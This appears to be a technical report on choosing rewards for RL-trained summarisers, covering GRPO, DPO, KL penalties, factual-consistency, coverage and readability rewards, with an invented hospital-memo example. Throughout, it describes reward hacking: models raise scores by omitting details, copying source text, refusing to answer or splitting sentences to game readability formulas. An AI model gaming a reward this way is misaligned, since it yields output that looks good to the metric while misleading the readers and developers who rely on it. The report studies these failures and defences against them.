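# Choosing reward signals for training summarisers: explicit quality criteria versus downstream task performance

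## How a reward trains a summariser, and two ways to set it

Automatic summarisation uses a computer to turn a long text into a short one that keeps what matters. Most programs that do this today are language models, neural networks that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. To train such a model by trial and error, a developer lets it write many summaries, gives each one a number called the reward, and adjusts the model so that summaries with high rewards become more probable. This report calls the model being trained the summariser. Papers on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies training by reward, call it the policy.

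The developer has to choose what the reward measures. An explicit-criteria reward scores the summary on named qualities, such as factual consistency with the source or readability. A downstream-task reward measures how well a reader does a task using the summary instead of the source. Both work with the same training procedure, but one can reward a change in the summaries that the other penalises.

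### Why imitation gave way to rewards

The older method is imitation. A developer collects sources with human-written reference summaries and trains the model to give a high probability to each token of the reference, given the source and the preceding reference tokens. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) gave two reasons why a model can do well at this and still write poor summaries. First, the model always continues a correct human text during training but continues its own text in use, so one early mistake leads to others. Researchers call this exposure bias. Second, imitation treats the wording of one summary as the right answer, although a source has many good summaries.

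Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, added that imitation does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. An invented fact and an unexpected synonym both count as departures from the reference. The objective also trains the model to imitate every reference in the data, including the bad ones.

Many reference summaries are bad. XSum, a widely used dataset of about 200,000 BBC news articles, takes the opening sentence of each article as the reference summary and the rest as the source, so the "summary" often contains facts that the source lacks. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, cite earlier work in which the source supported only 20% of the references. Their own raters assessed the references for 100 test articles, and in 23.6% of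 their answers they judged that the source supported the whole summary. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) reports that annotators ranked the references in XSum and another standard news dataset below the output of most automatic systems.

This last evidence points to a problem with those particular references more than with imitation. The benchmarking team hired freelance writers, got better summaries, and found that the best language model did about as well as the writers. But better references don't reduce exposure bias or cover the many wordings that a single reference leaves out.

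Training on a reward deals with both, because the model practises on text it has written itself and the score applies to the whole summary, whatever its wording. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) was an early example in text generation. It used REINFORCE, an algorithm that accepts any reward the developer defines. Paulus and colleagues applied the idea to news summaries with a reward that counted words shared with the reference, and warned that a model could raise this score without its summaries becoming more readable or relevant. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues showed in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) that a reward doesn't need references, using one based on answering questions about the source. Stiennon and colleagues and Roit and colleagues still used imitation as a first stage, starting reward training from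 a model that had already learned to summarise from references.

### One training step

A step begins with one source. The summariser writes several summaries of it, which differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A scoring function gives each summary a reward. Then comes the update, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into two factors. Writing $x$ for the source, $y$ for a summary, $\theta$ for the summariser's parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability it gives that summary, the change in the parameters is

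$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more probable. The advantage $A$ determines how far they move and, by its sign, whether they move in that direction or the opposite one.

It helps to set $A$ to the reward minus a baseline, which is an estimate of what a typical summary of this source would earn. If $A$ is the raw reward and every summary of an easy memo earns between 0.8 and 1, the update pushes all of them up, and only the small differences between their rewards carry any information. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Paulus and colleagues used as baseline the reward of the summary that the model writes when it always picks its most probable token. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard algorithm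 for training language models on rewards, trains a second network of similar size to predict the baseline, which takes a lot of memory.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops the second network and takes the baseline from the other samples. For a group of $G$ summaries with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of summary $i$ is

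$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Summaries above the group's average become more probable and those below it less so. Every token of a summary gets the same advantage, so forty good words and one wrong number go up or down together, and the model learns which part mattered only by comparing many samples. GRPO also limits the size of each update: once a token's probability has moved a set fraction in the wanted direction since sampling, the formula gives no credit for moving it further.

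Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe it as a measure of how much the rewards in the group disagree. When all the summaries score the same, it is zero and the group provides no training signal, because no summary scores above the mean. When it is small but not zero, dividing by it inflates the advantages. If seven summaries out of eight pass a check and one fails, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the division triples every advantage. If the group splits four to four, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division only doubles them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a bias towards sources whose summaries nearly all get the same score, at the expense of sources with more evenly split scores. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes leaving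 the division out, in a variant named Dr. GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* objects that a lopsided group may be a hard case where one or two samples found the right answer, which a developer would want to amplify. With summaries, however, the lone odd score may be the scorer's mistake, and the division then amplifies that mistake.

A run repeats this step over many sources, and the compute needed can be modest. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter summariser while keeping the model that reads its summaries frozen. Training for 80 steps took five to six hours on three H100 chips.

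### The KL penalty

Left alone, this procedure raises the reward by any route it finds, including routes that make the summaries worse. That is reward hacking: the score goes up and the quality it was meant to measure does not. The usual brake is a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). Stiennon and colleagues subtract it from the reward:

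$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reward training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. A summary that is equally probable under both models receives no penalty. With $\beta = 0.05$, a summary that has become 100 times as probable as it was at the start receives a penalty of $0.05 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.23. GRPO subtracts the penalty in the training objective instead of in the reward, so the advantages depend only on the scores.

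According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the summariser from settling on one way of writing and to keep its summaries similar to those the scoring model was trained on. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the penalty slows training and may bring no improvement, and that recent projects have dropped it where a fixed rule checks the answer. Ackermann and colleagues consider dropping it risky when the scorer is itself a trained model. But keeping it may not be enough. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on the scores of a judge model that did not reason before scoring, with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Scoring by a stronger judge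 showed similar reward hacking at every weight. The experiment was not specific to summaries, but many summary rewards come from this kind of scorer, and a developer who uses one cannot count on the penalty to make up for its errors.

### Reward models and DPO

Some qualities are easier to recognise than to write down as a rule. A developer can turn judgments of these qualities into a reward by showing people two summaries of the same source, asking which is better, and training a reward model to predict the choice. The model gives each summary $y$ a score $r(y)$. The standard assumption is that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices. The reward model can then score new summaries without more human comparisons,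 which is how Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used theirs.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one can skip the separate reward model. They start from the goal just described, a high reward minus a KL penalty. For any reward, there is a formula for the summariser that best meets this goal. Rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of the summariser's own probabilities, as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{start}})$ plus a term that depends only on the source and so cancels when two summaries of the same source are compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore trains the summariser directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the better summary relative to the worse, each measured against the starting model. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation.

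The pairs can come from any reward, not just from people. The developer scores several summaries and pairs a higher-scoring one with a lower-scoring one. In the basic recipe, however, the starting model writes both summaries, so late in training the summariser is still learning from mistakes it may no longer make. *DeepSeekMath* offers indirect evidence that this matters. It tested a simpler method, which trains a model on its own correct answers to mathematics problems. Answers sampled from the current model worked about as well as answers from the starting model early in training, and clearly better later.

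### What the score stands for

Recent work has trained models on both kinds of reward with GRPO. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) uses an explicit-criteria reward. A model writes several candidate notes from a medical dialogue, and the reward combines precision and recall over factual claims. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) describes a downstream-task reward. A summariser condenses a record of past interactions, another model predicts answers from the summary alone, and the reward is the accuracy of these predictions minus a length penalty. A model that does the task from the summary alone is called a reader model, and it is usually frozen during training.

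The distinction is older than reward training. In research on evaluating summaries, intrinsic evaluation measures a summary's own qualities, while extrinsic evaluation measures how well people or models do a task with it. *Summarization from Medical Documents*, a survey, lists readability and fidelity to the source among the intrinsic criteria. Its example of an extrinsic test is reading comprehension, which checks whether people answer questions the same way from the summary as from the full document. Pu (2023), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, had people use summaries for question answering, text classification and judging how similar two texts are. An explicit-criteria reward uses intrinsic evaluation inside the training loop, and a downstream-task reward uses extrinsic evaluation there.

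The distinction between explicit-criteria and downstream-task rewards is separate from the distinction between direct measures and proxies. A direct measure is the outcome one cares about, such as careful human judgement or success on the real task. A proxy is a signal that correlates with that outcome and is used in its place because it is easier to obtain. Ackermann and colleagues write the direct measure as a true reward $R^*$, which nobody can compute during training, and count reward models, rule-based checks and AI judges all as proxies for it. If the outcome that matters is what a nurse does on the ward, a downstream-task reward based on a reader model answering prepared questions is also a proxy. An intrinsic evaluation can be the direct measure when the goal is careful readers' judgement of the text itself.

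### A hospital memo

An invented example shows how much the choice of reward matters. A hospital memo reports that a pump on Ward B gave 5 times the set dose, and that the hospital has withdrawn 12 pumps until 17 March. The summariser writes four summaries of the memo. One reward uses an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether a statement follows from a given text. This reward is 1 if the model judges that the whole summary follows from the memo, and 0 if not. The other reward is the share of four questions that a reader model answers correctly from the summary: which ward had the faulty pump, how many times the set dose it gave, how many pumps the hospital has withdrawn, and until what date.

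| Summary | Entailment reward | Advantage | Question reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "A ward had a problem with a device." | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1.68 |
| B: "A pump on Ward B gave five times the set dose, and the hospital has withdrawn 12 pumps until 17 March." | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.76 |
| C: "A pump on Ward E gave five times the set dose, and the hospital has withdrawn 12 pumps until 17 March." | 0 | −1.73 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
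| D: "Pump, Ward B. Dose: 5 times set. Pumps withdrawn: 12. Until: 17 March." | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.76 |

The entailment rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so B's advantage is 0.25 / 0.43, or +0.58. The question rewards have a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.41.

The entailment reward scores A and B equally, because A is true and the reward doesn't measure usefulness. The update therefore reinforces both equally, and a summariser that only wrote sentences like A would get the maximum score. Worse, once all its samples look like A, every sample in a group scores 1, so the advantages are zero and training can't move the summariser back towards B.

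The question reward ranks A last, but it gives C a positive advantage even though C names the wrong ward, so this step makes the false summary slightly more probable. This happens because A's zero lowers the mean to 0.69, just below C's 0.75. Without A in the group, C's advantage falls to −1.41, with the same text and the same reward. Even then, C scores the same as a summary that left the ward out, which would also get three questions right. The difference matters to the staff of Ward B, who might go on using a faulty pump because the summary named another ward.

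The conflict is even clearer with DPO, where pairs built from the entailment reward train the summariser to prefer A to C, and pairs built from the question reward train it to do the opposite.

Neither reward distinguishes B from D, because both summaries are true and answer all four questions, and neither reward measures how they read. The KL penalty might favour B a little if the starting model learned from ordinary prose and assigns a low probability to a bare list, but that would be a side effect of its training, unrelated to what the reader needs. It also isn't obvious that B should score higher. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, argued that a general-purpose summary is an illusion, and that the right summary depends on the situation, the audience and the use. A nurse new to the ward may be better served by B's full sentence, while a clerk who has to enter the withdrawal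 in a stock system may prefer D.

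## Rewarding factual consistency

The entailment reward in the hospital example measures factual consistency, which means that the source supports everything the summary states. Consistency differs from truth because it allows mistakes repeated from the source but rules out correct details added from general knowledge. The reward is attractive because a program can usually compute it from the source and the summary, without reference summaries or human raters. However, a summariser can also raise it by leaving things out, which is a recurring problem.

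### How a program computes the score

Early metrics fed an entailment model the whole source and the whole summary at once and often did poorly, according to Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. Later ones cut the texts into pieces. AlignScore compares every piece $s$ of the summary $S$ with every piece $d$ of the source $D$, keeps the best match for each $s$, and averages:

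$$\text{AlignScore}(S, D) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max_{d \in D} \text{align}(s, d).$$

SummaC works on single sentences. For each summary sentence, a small trained network uses the full distribution of entailment scores rather than only the maximum. Splitting the texts is a drawback when a summary sentence combines facts from two distant passages, because there may be no single piece of the source that supports all of it.

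Entailment models also accept some details that are not in the source. In one case from Roit and colleagues, a summary described Kevin O'Malley as the Irish ambassador, though the article never mentioned his job. Human raters found 28 summaries with small additions like this, and the entailment model had accepted most of them, perhaps because it drew on facts learned in training.

SBERTScore takes less compute than AlignScore. It keeps the same formula but replaces entailment with the similarity of sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes so that sentences close in meaning have similar vectors. It can detect a summary that is off topic, but it is likely to miss small changes that make a statement false, since the hospital summary that names Ward E is almost the same sentence as the one that names Ward B. Counting shared words is even more prone to this error.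 Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, give the example of "pneumonia is seen" and "pneumonia is not seen", which share nearly all their words.

Question-based metrics turn the summary into a reading test. The program picks key phrases from the summary, such as "Ward E", writes a question that each phrase answers, answers the questions from the source, and compares the two sets of answers. The source gives "Ward B", so the mismatch shows that the summary is wrong and also which words are wrong. The price is a chain of several models, each of which can make mistakes, where an entailment model needs one pass. And because the questions come from the summary, a fact that the summary omits never produces a question. (Writing the questions from the source and answering them from the summary is a different measure, closer to a downstream task.)

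The remaining method uses a fact extractor, a program that turns a text into a fixed list of values, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Comparing the summary's list with another text's can catch a wrong negation, but a wrong adjective leaves the list unchanged. A developer also has to know in advance which facts matter, which is feasible for chest X-rays and much harder for news.

### Agreement with a radiologist

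Zhang and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to train a summariser directly on a factual correctness reward. Their model condensed a radiologist's detailed findings into a short conclusion. An extractor checked both the model's conclusion and the radiologist's own for 14 chest observations, and the reward was the share of observations on which the two agreed. This reward is unusual in that it compares the output with a human summary, so it penalises omitting a finding as much as inventing one.

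Training also included a reward for word overlap with the radiologist's conclusion and an imitation term to keep the text readable. On reports from Stanford University Hospital, the factual F1 score, which combines precision and recall over the observations, rose from 55.9 to 64.5. Two radiologists compared summaries of 50 reports and preferred the trained model on factual correctness in 31% of comparisons and the baseline in 14%. They preferred the baseline on fluency, by 33% to 7%.

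The extractor may account for only part of the improvement. Training on word overlap without the extractor already raised the score to 63.2. Both rewards compared the output with a human conclusion, which discouraged empty summaries. The baseline wrote the stock sentence "no significant interval change" in 34% of its outputs, the trained model in 24% and the radiologists in 17%.

### An entailment reward for news

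Roit and colleagues dropped the comparison with a human summary. They started from an 11-billion-parameter model that had learned from XSum's one-sentence references, and used an entailment model of the same size as the scorer. For a whole summary, their reward amounts to

$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(x \text{ entails } y) \;-\; \alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

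Because of the logarithm, the score falls steeply as the entailment probability approaches zero. A summary with a probability of 0.5 scores −0.7 on the first part of the formula, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores −4.6. The rest of the formula is the KL penalty. Dividing the formula by $1-\alpha$ gives the form used earlier, with $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the relative strength of the penalty from 0.11 to 0.25.

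The team trained one model at each weight. Three raters then answered yes-or-no questions about each summary for 100 test articles. They were told to answer "no" for even a slight fault.

| | Starting model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the entailment model | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Salient, according to raters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
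| Concise, according to raters | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Summary tokens that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Copying score (roughly, length of copied spans) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

At the lower weight, the share of summaries judged to be supported rose by 31 points according to the entailment model and by 29 according to the raters. So the improvement was real, even though the entailment model put the share far too high. Using the entailment model as a reward also worked better than using it to filter the training data. When the team used it to remove unsupported references and then trained by imitation, raters found only 31.3% of the summaries supported.

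The two settings differ in both KL weight and sampling, which was more random at the lower weight. But in a separate series of runs that varied the two factors independently, a weaker KL penalty still gave higher entailment scores, shorter summaries and more words taken from the article. Long copied passages remained rare.

The shortening did no visible harm here, since raters found the shorter summaries more salient as well as more concise. XSum may be a favourable case, because the starting model had learned from its references to add unsupported details, and deleting one of those makes a summary both shorter and better. The changes during training are less reassuring. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the entailment verdict on a summary flipped between two checkpoints, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the summary had lost a detail such as a place or time,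 and in 13 a broader phrase had replaced a specific one, as when "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. A 220-million-parameter model trained with the higher KL weight shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the references.

### Two weak metrics that agree

An 11-billion-parameter scorer takes a lot of compute to run. Ye and colleagues used metric scores directly as rewards and found that the summariser often lost abilities it already had unless both it and the metric were large. They therefore turned the scores of two metrics that need little compute, SBERTScore and SummaC, into preferences and trained with DPO.

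For each source, the model writes two similar summaries. One is the top result of beam search, a procedure that extends several partial summaries at once and keeps the most probable. The other is either the second result of the same search or the text the model produces by always taking the most probable next token. The summaries are deliberately similar because, when two differ in a single phrase, a preference between them teaches the model about that phrase, with little interference from style or structure.

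Each metric then scores both summaries. The two scales are not comparable, so Ye and colleagues consider only which summary scores higher on each metric. They keep the pair for training if the same summary scores higher on both, and discard it if the metrics disagree. This removed 27.3% to 37.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset.

Keeping only the pairs on which both metrics agree makes the labels more accurate. If each metric picks the better summary 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 49% of pairs and both wrong on 9%, so 84% of the pairs that pass the filter have the correct label. However, the filter doesn't remove mistakes that the metrics share, and neither SBERTScore nor SummaC penalises a summary for leaving out information.

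The experiments used XSum and TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries. The four models were BART, an older summarisation model with 406 million parameters, and three language models with 3 to 7 billion. On TL;DR, Ye and colleagues also compared their method with training on human preferences, in which people had chosen the better summary overall. The figures are AlignScores:

| Model | XSum: before | XSum: agreement method | TL;DR: before | TL;DR: human preferences | TL;DR: agreement method |
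|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | not tested | 90.9 |

BART gained almost 25 points on XSum, while LLaMA gained fewer than 3. BART had been trained to imitate XSum's unreliable references, whereas LLaMA received only an instruction to summarise and started with a much higher score. Much of BART's gain may therefore come from reversing the effects of that training.

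AlignScore was not used in training, which makes the gains more credible, but it works much like SummaC. FactCC, an older entailment classifier, also gave higher scores to all four models on both datasets. No human raters checked the summaries, so the evidence for better factual consistency is weaker here than in Roit and colleagues' XSum experiment.

Training was more reliable with two metrics than with one. With only one, it lowered AlignScore in 13 of the 32 combinations of metric, model, dataset and type of pair. For example, GPT-J trained on SummaC labels alone fell from 59.7 to 54.1 on XSum with one type of pair. Training with both metrics raised the score in every combination, even without the filter. Adding the filter improved 11 of 16 combinations, in one case from 78.5 to 86.6, and slightly lowered the other five. Ye and colleagues also tested an earlier rule that always labels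 the beam-search summary as better, because such summaries are more consistent on average. Applied to pairs of similar summaries, the rule lowered BART's score on XSum from 61.9 to 36.3, while metric labels for the same type of pair raised it to 86.1. Knowing that beam-search summaries are more consistent on average evidently does little to identify which of two nearly identical summaries has the error.

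Training on human preferences lowered AlignScore for all three models tested, while FactCC fell for two and rose for GPT-J. The annotators judged overall quality, and Ye and colleagues cite earlier findings that such judgements often overlook factual errors. Roit and colleagues had found a compatible result on the same dataset, where published summaries from a model trained on human preferences were longer than those of their own supervised model (37 tokens against 28) and about equally likely to pass the entailment model.

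The result reverses when summaries are judged on overall quality. Ye and colleagues had a ChatGPT model compare summaries of 500 sources from each dataset. It preferred the starting model's summaries to the new ones in seven of eight comparisons, though some margins were small, and preferred the preference-trained model's summaries to the new ones in all three. Its explanations mostly cited detail that the new summaries had left out. Ye and colleagues point out that this judge may favour the same qualities as models trained on human preferences. But its instructions called for the most important points without too much specificity, so it was not told to favour detail for its own sake.

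### Why leaving things out raises the score

Suppose each claim in a summary has a 5% chance of being unsupported by the source, independently of the others. The chance that the source supports the whole summary is then $0.95^n$ for $n$ claims, which is 95% for one claim, 77% for five and 60% for ten. If a summary is rewarded only when the source supports all of its claims, each added claim lowers the expected reward, however useful the claim is.

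A reward equal to the share of supported claims avoids this penalty, because its expected value is 95% at any length. But some claims are more likely to be unsupported than others, so a model can raise the share by dropping exact names, numbers and dates and keeping vague statements. It can also raise the share by copying text from the source.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied these effects in question answering, where a model writes an answer from passages that a search has found. Let $\rho$ be the share of copied sentences, and let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the passages support. The reward is

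$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

Copied sentences are nearly always supported, so $s_c$ exceeds $s_a$ and the reward rises with $\rho$ even if the model's own sentences become no more reliable. GRPO training without a KL penalty raised the reward of a 9-billion-parameter model from 87.1% to 98.9%. The copied share of its text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. They also contained the expected short answers less often, with the rate falling from 45.5% to 27.6%.

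The usual defences led to other problems. A KL penalty kept copying near its original level, but refusals to answer rose from 6.1% to 14.7% and more sentences contained no information. With a penalty on copying, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

Pham and colleagues then changed the reward so that a sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it itself, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. GRPO compares individual sentences instead of whole answers. Across four models and five datasets, this cut the error rate of self-written sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Applying the method to summaries would take some adaptation, since there is often no question to use in checking whether a sentence adds anything. Copying is also less clearly a fault in summarisation, where a well-chosen sentence from the source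 may be what the reader needs.

### Correcting only the wrong words

One cause of the shortening is that GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole text. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that errors made up an average of only 2.77% of a response's tokens in a test on financial questions, so a penalty on the whole response falls mostly on correct tokens.

The method has a language model extract the factual claims from a response, check each against the source and mark the words responsible for any error. Each token in those words gets an advantage of −1. The tokens of supported claims split an equal positive total, so with 2 wrong tokens and 20 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.1. A response without errors produces no update, which removes the incentive to pad responses with safe facts.

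This made responses more accurate but did not restore the lost detail. On RAGTruth, a dataset of several kinds of text written from sources, the share of error-free responses from an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 40.4% to 98.4%, while informativeness, measured against the untrained model's responses, fell to 71.1%. Ordinary GRPO, rewarded with the share of correct claims, produced 92.0% error-free responses and 73.8% informativeness. Li and colleagues also multiply the two measures into a combined score, which for a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 62.2% before training to 53.3% after.

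The method also depends on the checker not raising false alarms. In an experiment on the financial questions, the combined score fell from 53.6% to 48.7% when the checker missed a fifth of the wrong tokens, and to 33.2% when it marked a fifth of the supported tokens as wrong.

Other recent methods find the relevant words differently. *TIAO* (2026) alters the source to find which summary tokens depend on it, then concentrates the updates on those tokens. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses no reward and instead trains the summariser to classify each token as correct or corrupted, using summaries with inserted errors such as "October" for "November". None of these token labels can mark an omission, because a missing fact has no tokens in the summary.

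### Rewarding coverage as well

A reward that penalises omissions needs some account of what the summary should contain. The clinical-note reward described earlier penalises them by measuring recall over factual claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist prepared before training and scores both how much of it a response covers and how accurate the response is. Preparing the checklists and training the reward models took 20 hours. Computing the rewards then took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a common method that checks each claim by search.

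A developer without a checklist can reward the number of supported claims, but this creates the opposite temptation. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined a reward for answers written from memory that adds three terms:

$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda_1 \log(1+S) + \lambda_2 J.$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims, $S$ the number that outside evidence supports, and $J$ a judge model's rating of relevance. Even the first term favours length, since one correct claim earns 0.5 and nine earn 0.9. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model on this reward, 36% of its biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant. They had the resources for only a tenth of the original training, so this result is weak evidence of what the full method achieves. The risk of irrelevant claims could be greater in summarisation, because the source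 supports many claims that a good summary would leave out.

*LOOMSUM* (2026) has a stricter measure for summaries of long documents with tables. It gives credit for a claim in the reference summary only if the new summary expresses that claim and the source supports the new wording. A summary loses credit if it is vague or if irrelevant filler displaces the important claims. *LOOMSUM* uses this measure for evaluation. Using it as a training reward would again require good references.

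Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, control coverage without references, in summaries of hospital stays. A model writes eight summaries from a set of patient records, and a checker labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the records. Writing $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ for the three counts and $n$ for their total, each summary gets the score

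$$U = n_A - 3n_B - 0.5n_C + 0.25\min(n, 12) - \text{penalties for repetition and stock phrases}.$$

With no penalties, a summary with eleven supported claims and one contradicted claim scores 11, while one with three supported claims and no errors scores 3.75. A reward for the share of supported claims would rank the second summary higher. Liu and colleagues then form DPO pairs from summaries whose scores differ by at least 2 and whose claim counts differ by at most six. The preferred summary may have no more than two apparent contradictions, and the rejected one must have at least one that the checker flags by a wide margin.

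The checker was poor at judging single claims, and only about 29% of those wide-margin flags were correct. The signal was clearer over whole summaries, where the preferred ones averaged 0.5 apparent contradictions and the rejected ones 4.8. After training on 1,513 pairs, the rate of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9%, as measured by the same checker. When measured with GPT-4o, which was not used in training, the rate fell from 11.6% to 6.4%, and the number of supported claims per summary rose from 12.0 to 14.6. Two researchers in clinical text generation, who did not know which model wrote each summary, preferred the trained model on faithfulness in 56 of 100 assessments and the starting model in 18. They also preferred the trained model on preserving important information, by 47 to 20.

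To test the coverage controls, Liu and colleagues built pairs without them. In these pairs, the preferred summaries had on average 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones. By GPT-4o's count, models trained on them wrote 12.4 supported claims per summary, against 13.1 with the controls, and had a contradiction rate of 8.6%, against 7.4%. They also repeated themselves about five times as much as models trained with the controls. They still wrote slightly more supported claims than the starting model, which wrote 12.0.

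The improvement was much smaller on new data. For 1,000 patients from a later collection of records, GPT-4o found contradictions in 10.2% of the trained model's claims and 11.2% of the starting model's. Both models made about ten claims per summary.

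## Rewarding readability

A summary can be accurate and complete and still be too hard for its reader. A patient, for example, may recognise few of the terms in a summary of her own hospital stay. Formulas for readability have existed for decades, and they are easy to use as a reward because a program computes them by counting, without a reference summary or a second model. But a summariser can improve the counts without making its summaries easier to understand.

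### What the formulas count

Research on plain-language summaries most often uses the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs to follow a text:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

Under the Flesch-Kincaid formula, a sentence of 20 words and 30 syllables scores 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59, or grade 9.9. Splitting the same words into two sentences of ten lowers the grade to 6.0. This increases a reward for lower grades without adding any explanation. Flesch Reading Ease uses the same two averages, words per sentence and syllables per word, with different coefficients. Higher scores mean easier text, and the split raises the score from 59.6 to 69.8.

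Explaining a term can even lower the reward. "The patient has ptosis" scores 3.7, because "ptosis" has only two syllables, but adding "which means a drooping of the upper eyelid" raises the score to 5.8. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) gives "ptosis" as an example of a word whose difficulty the formulas don't capture. In its patient summaries, a retrieval step supplied medical terms with lay definitions, and the paper suggests that this added vocabulary caused much of the extra difficulty the formulas measured.

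The hospital memo shows how much depends on the way a developer turns the grade into a reward. These are the scores of its four summaries, counting numerals as spoken words:

| Summary | Grade | Distance from grade 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A: true but vague | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| B: full sentence, correct | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| C: full sentence, wrong ward | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| D: list, correct | 1.1 | 4.9 |

A reward for the lowest grade ranks the list first and the vague sentence second. A reward for closeness to grade 6 reverses the order and ranks summaries B and C joint first. Under either reward, the false summary scores the same as the true one because "B" and "E" have one syllable each.

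A text's topic also affects its Flesch-Kincaid score. Ehara (2026), in *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts*, proves that under a standard statistical model of topics, as a text gets longer, its score approaches a value that depends only on its mix of topics, which here includes style and genre. In real documents, the content words of one half predicted the grade of the other half with a correlation of 0.78 in one collection and 0.88 in another. Ehara points out that vocabulary may reflect real difficulty, so this doesn't prove the formula wrong. GRPO compares summaries of the same source, so the effect of topic largely cancels if the reward simply favours lower grades. It doesn't cancel if the reward sets a fixed target grade. To reach grade 6, a summary of a kidney study may have to lose many more long words than a summary of a football match.

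### Agreement with people's ratings

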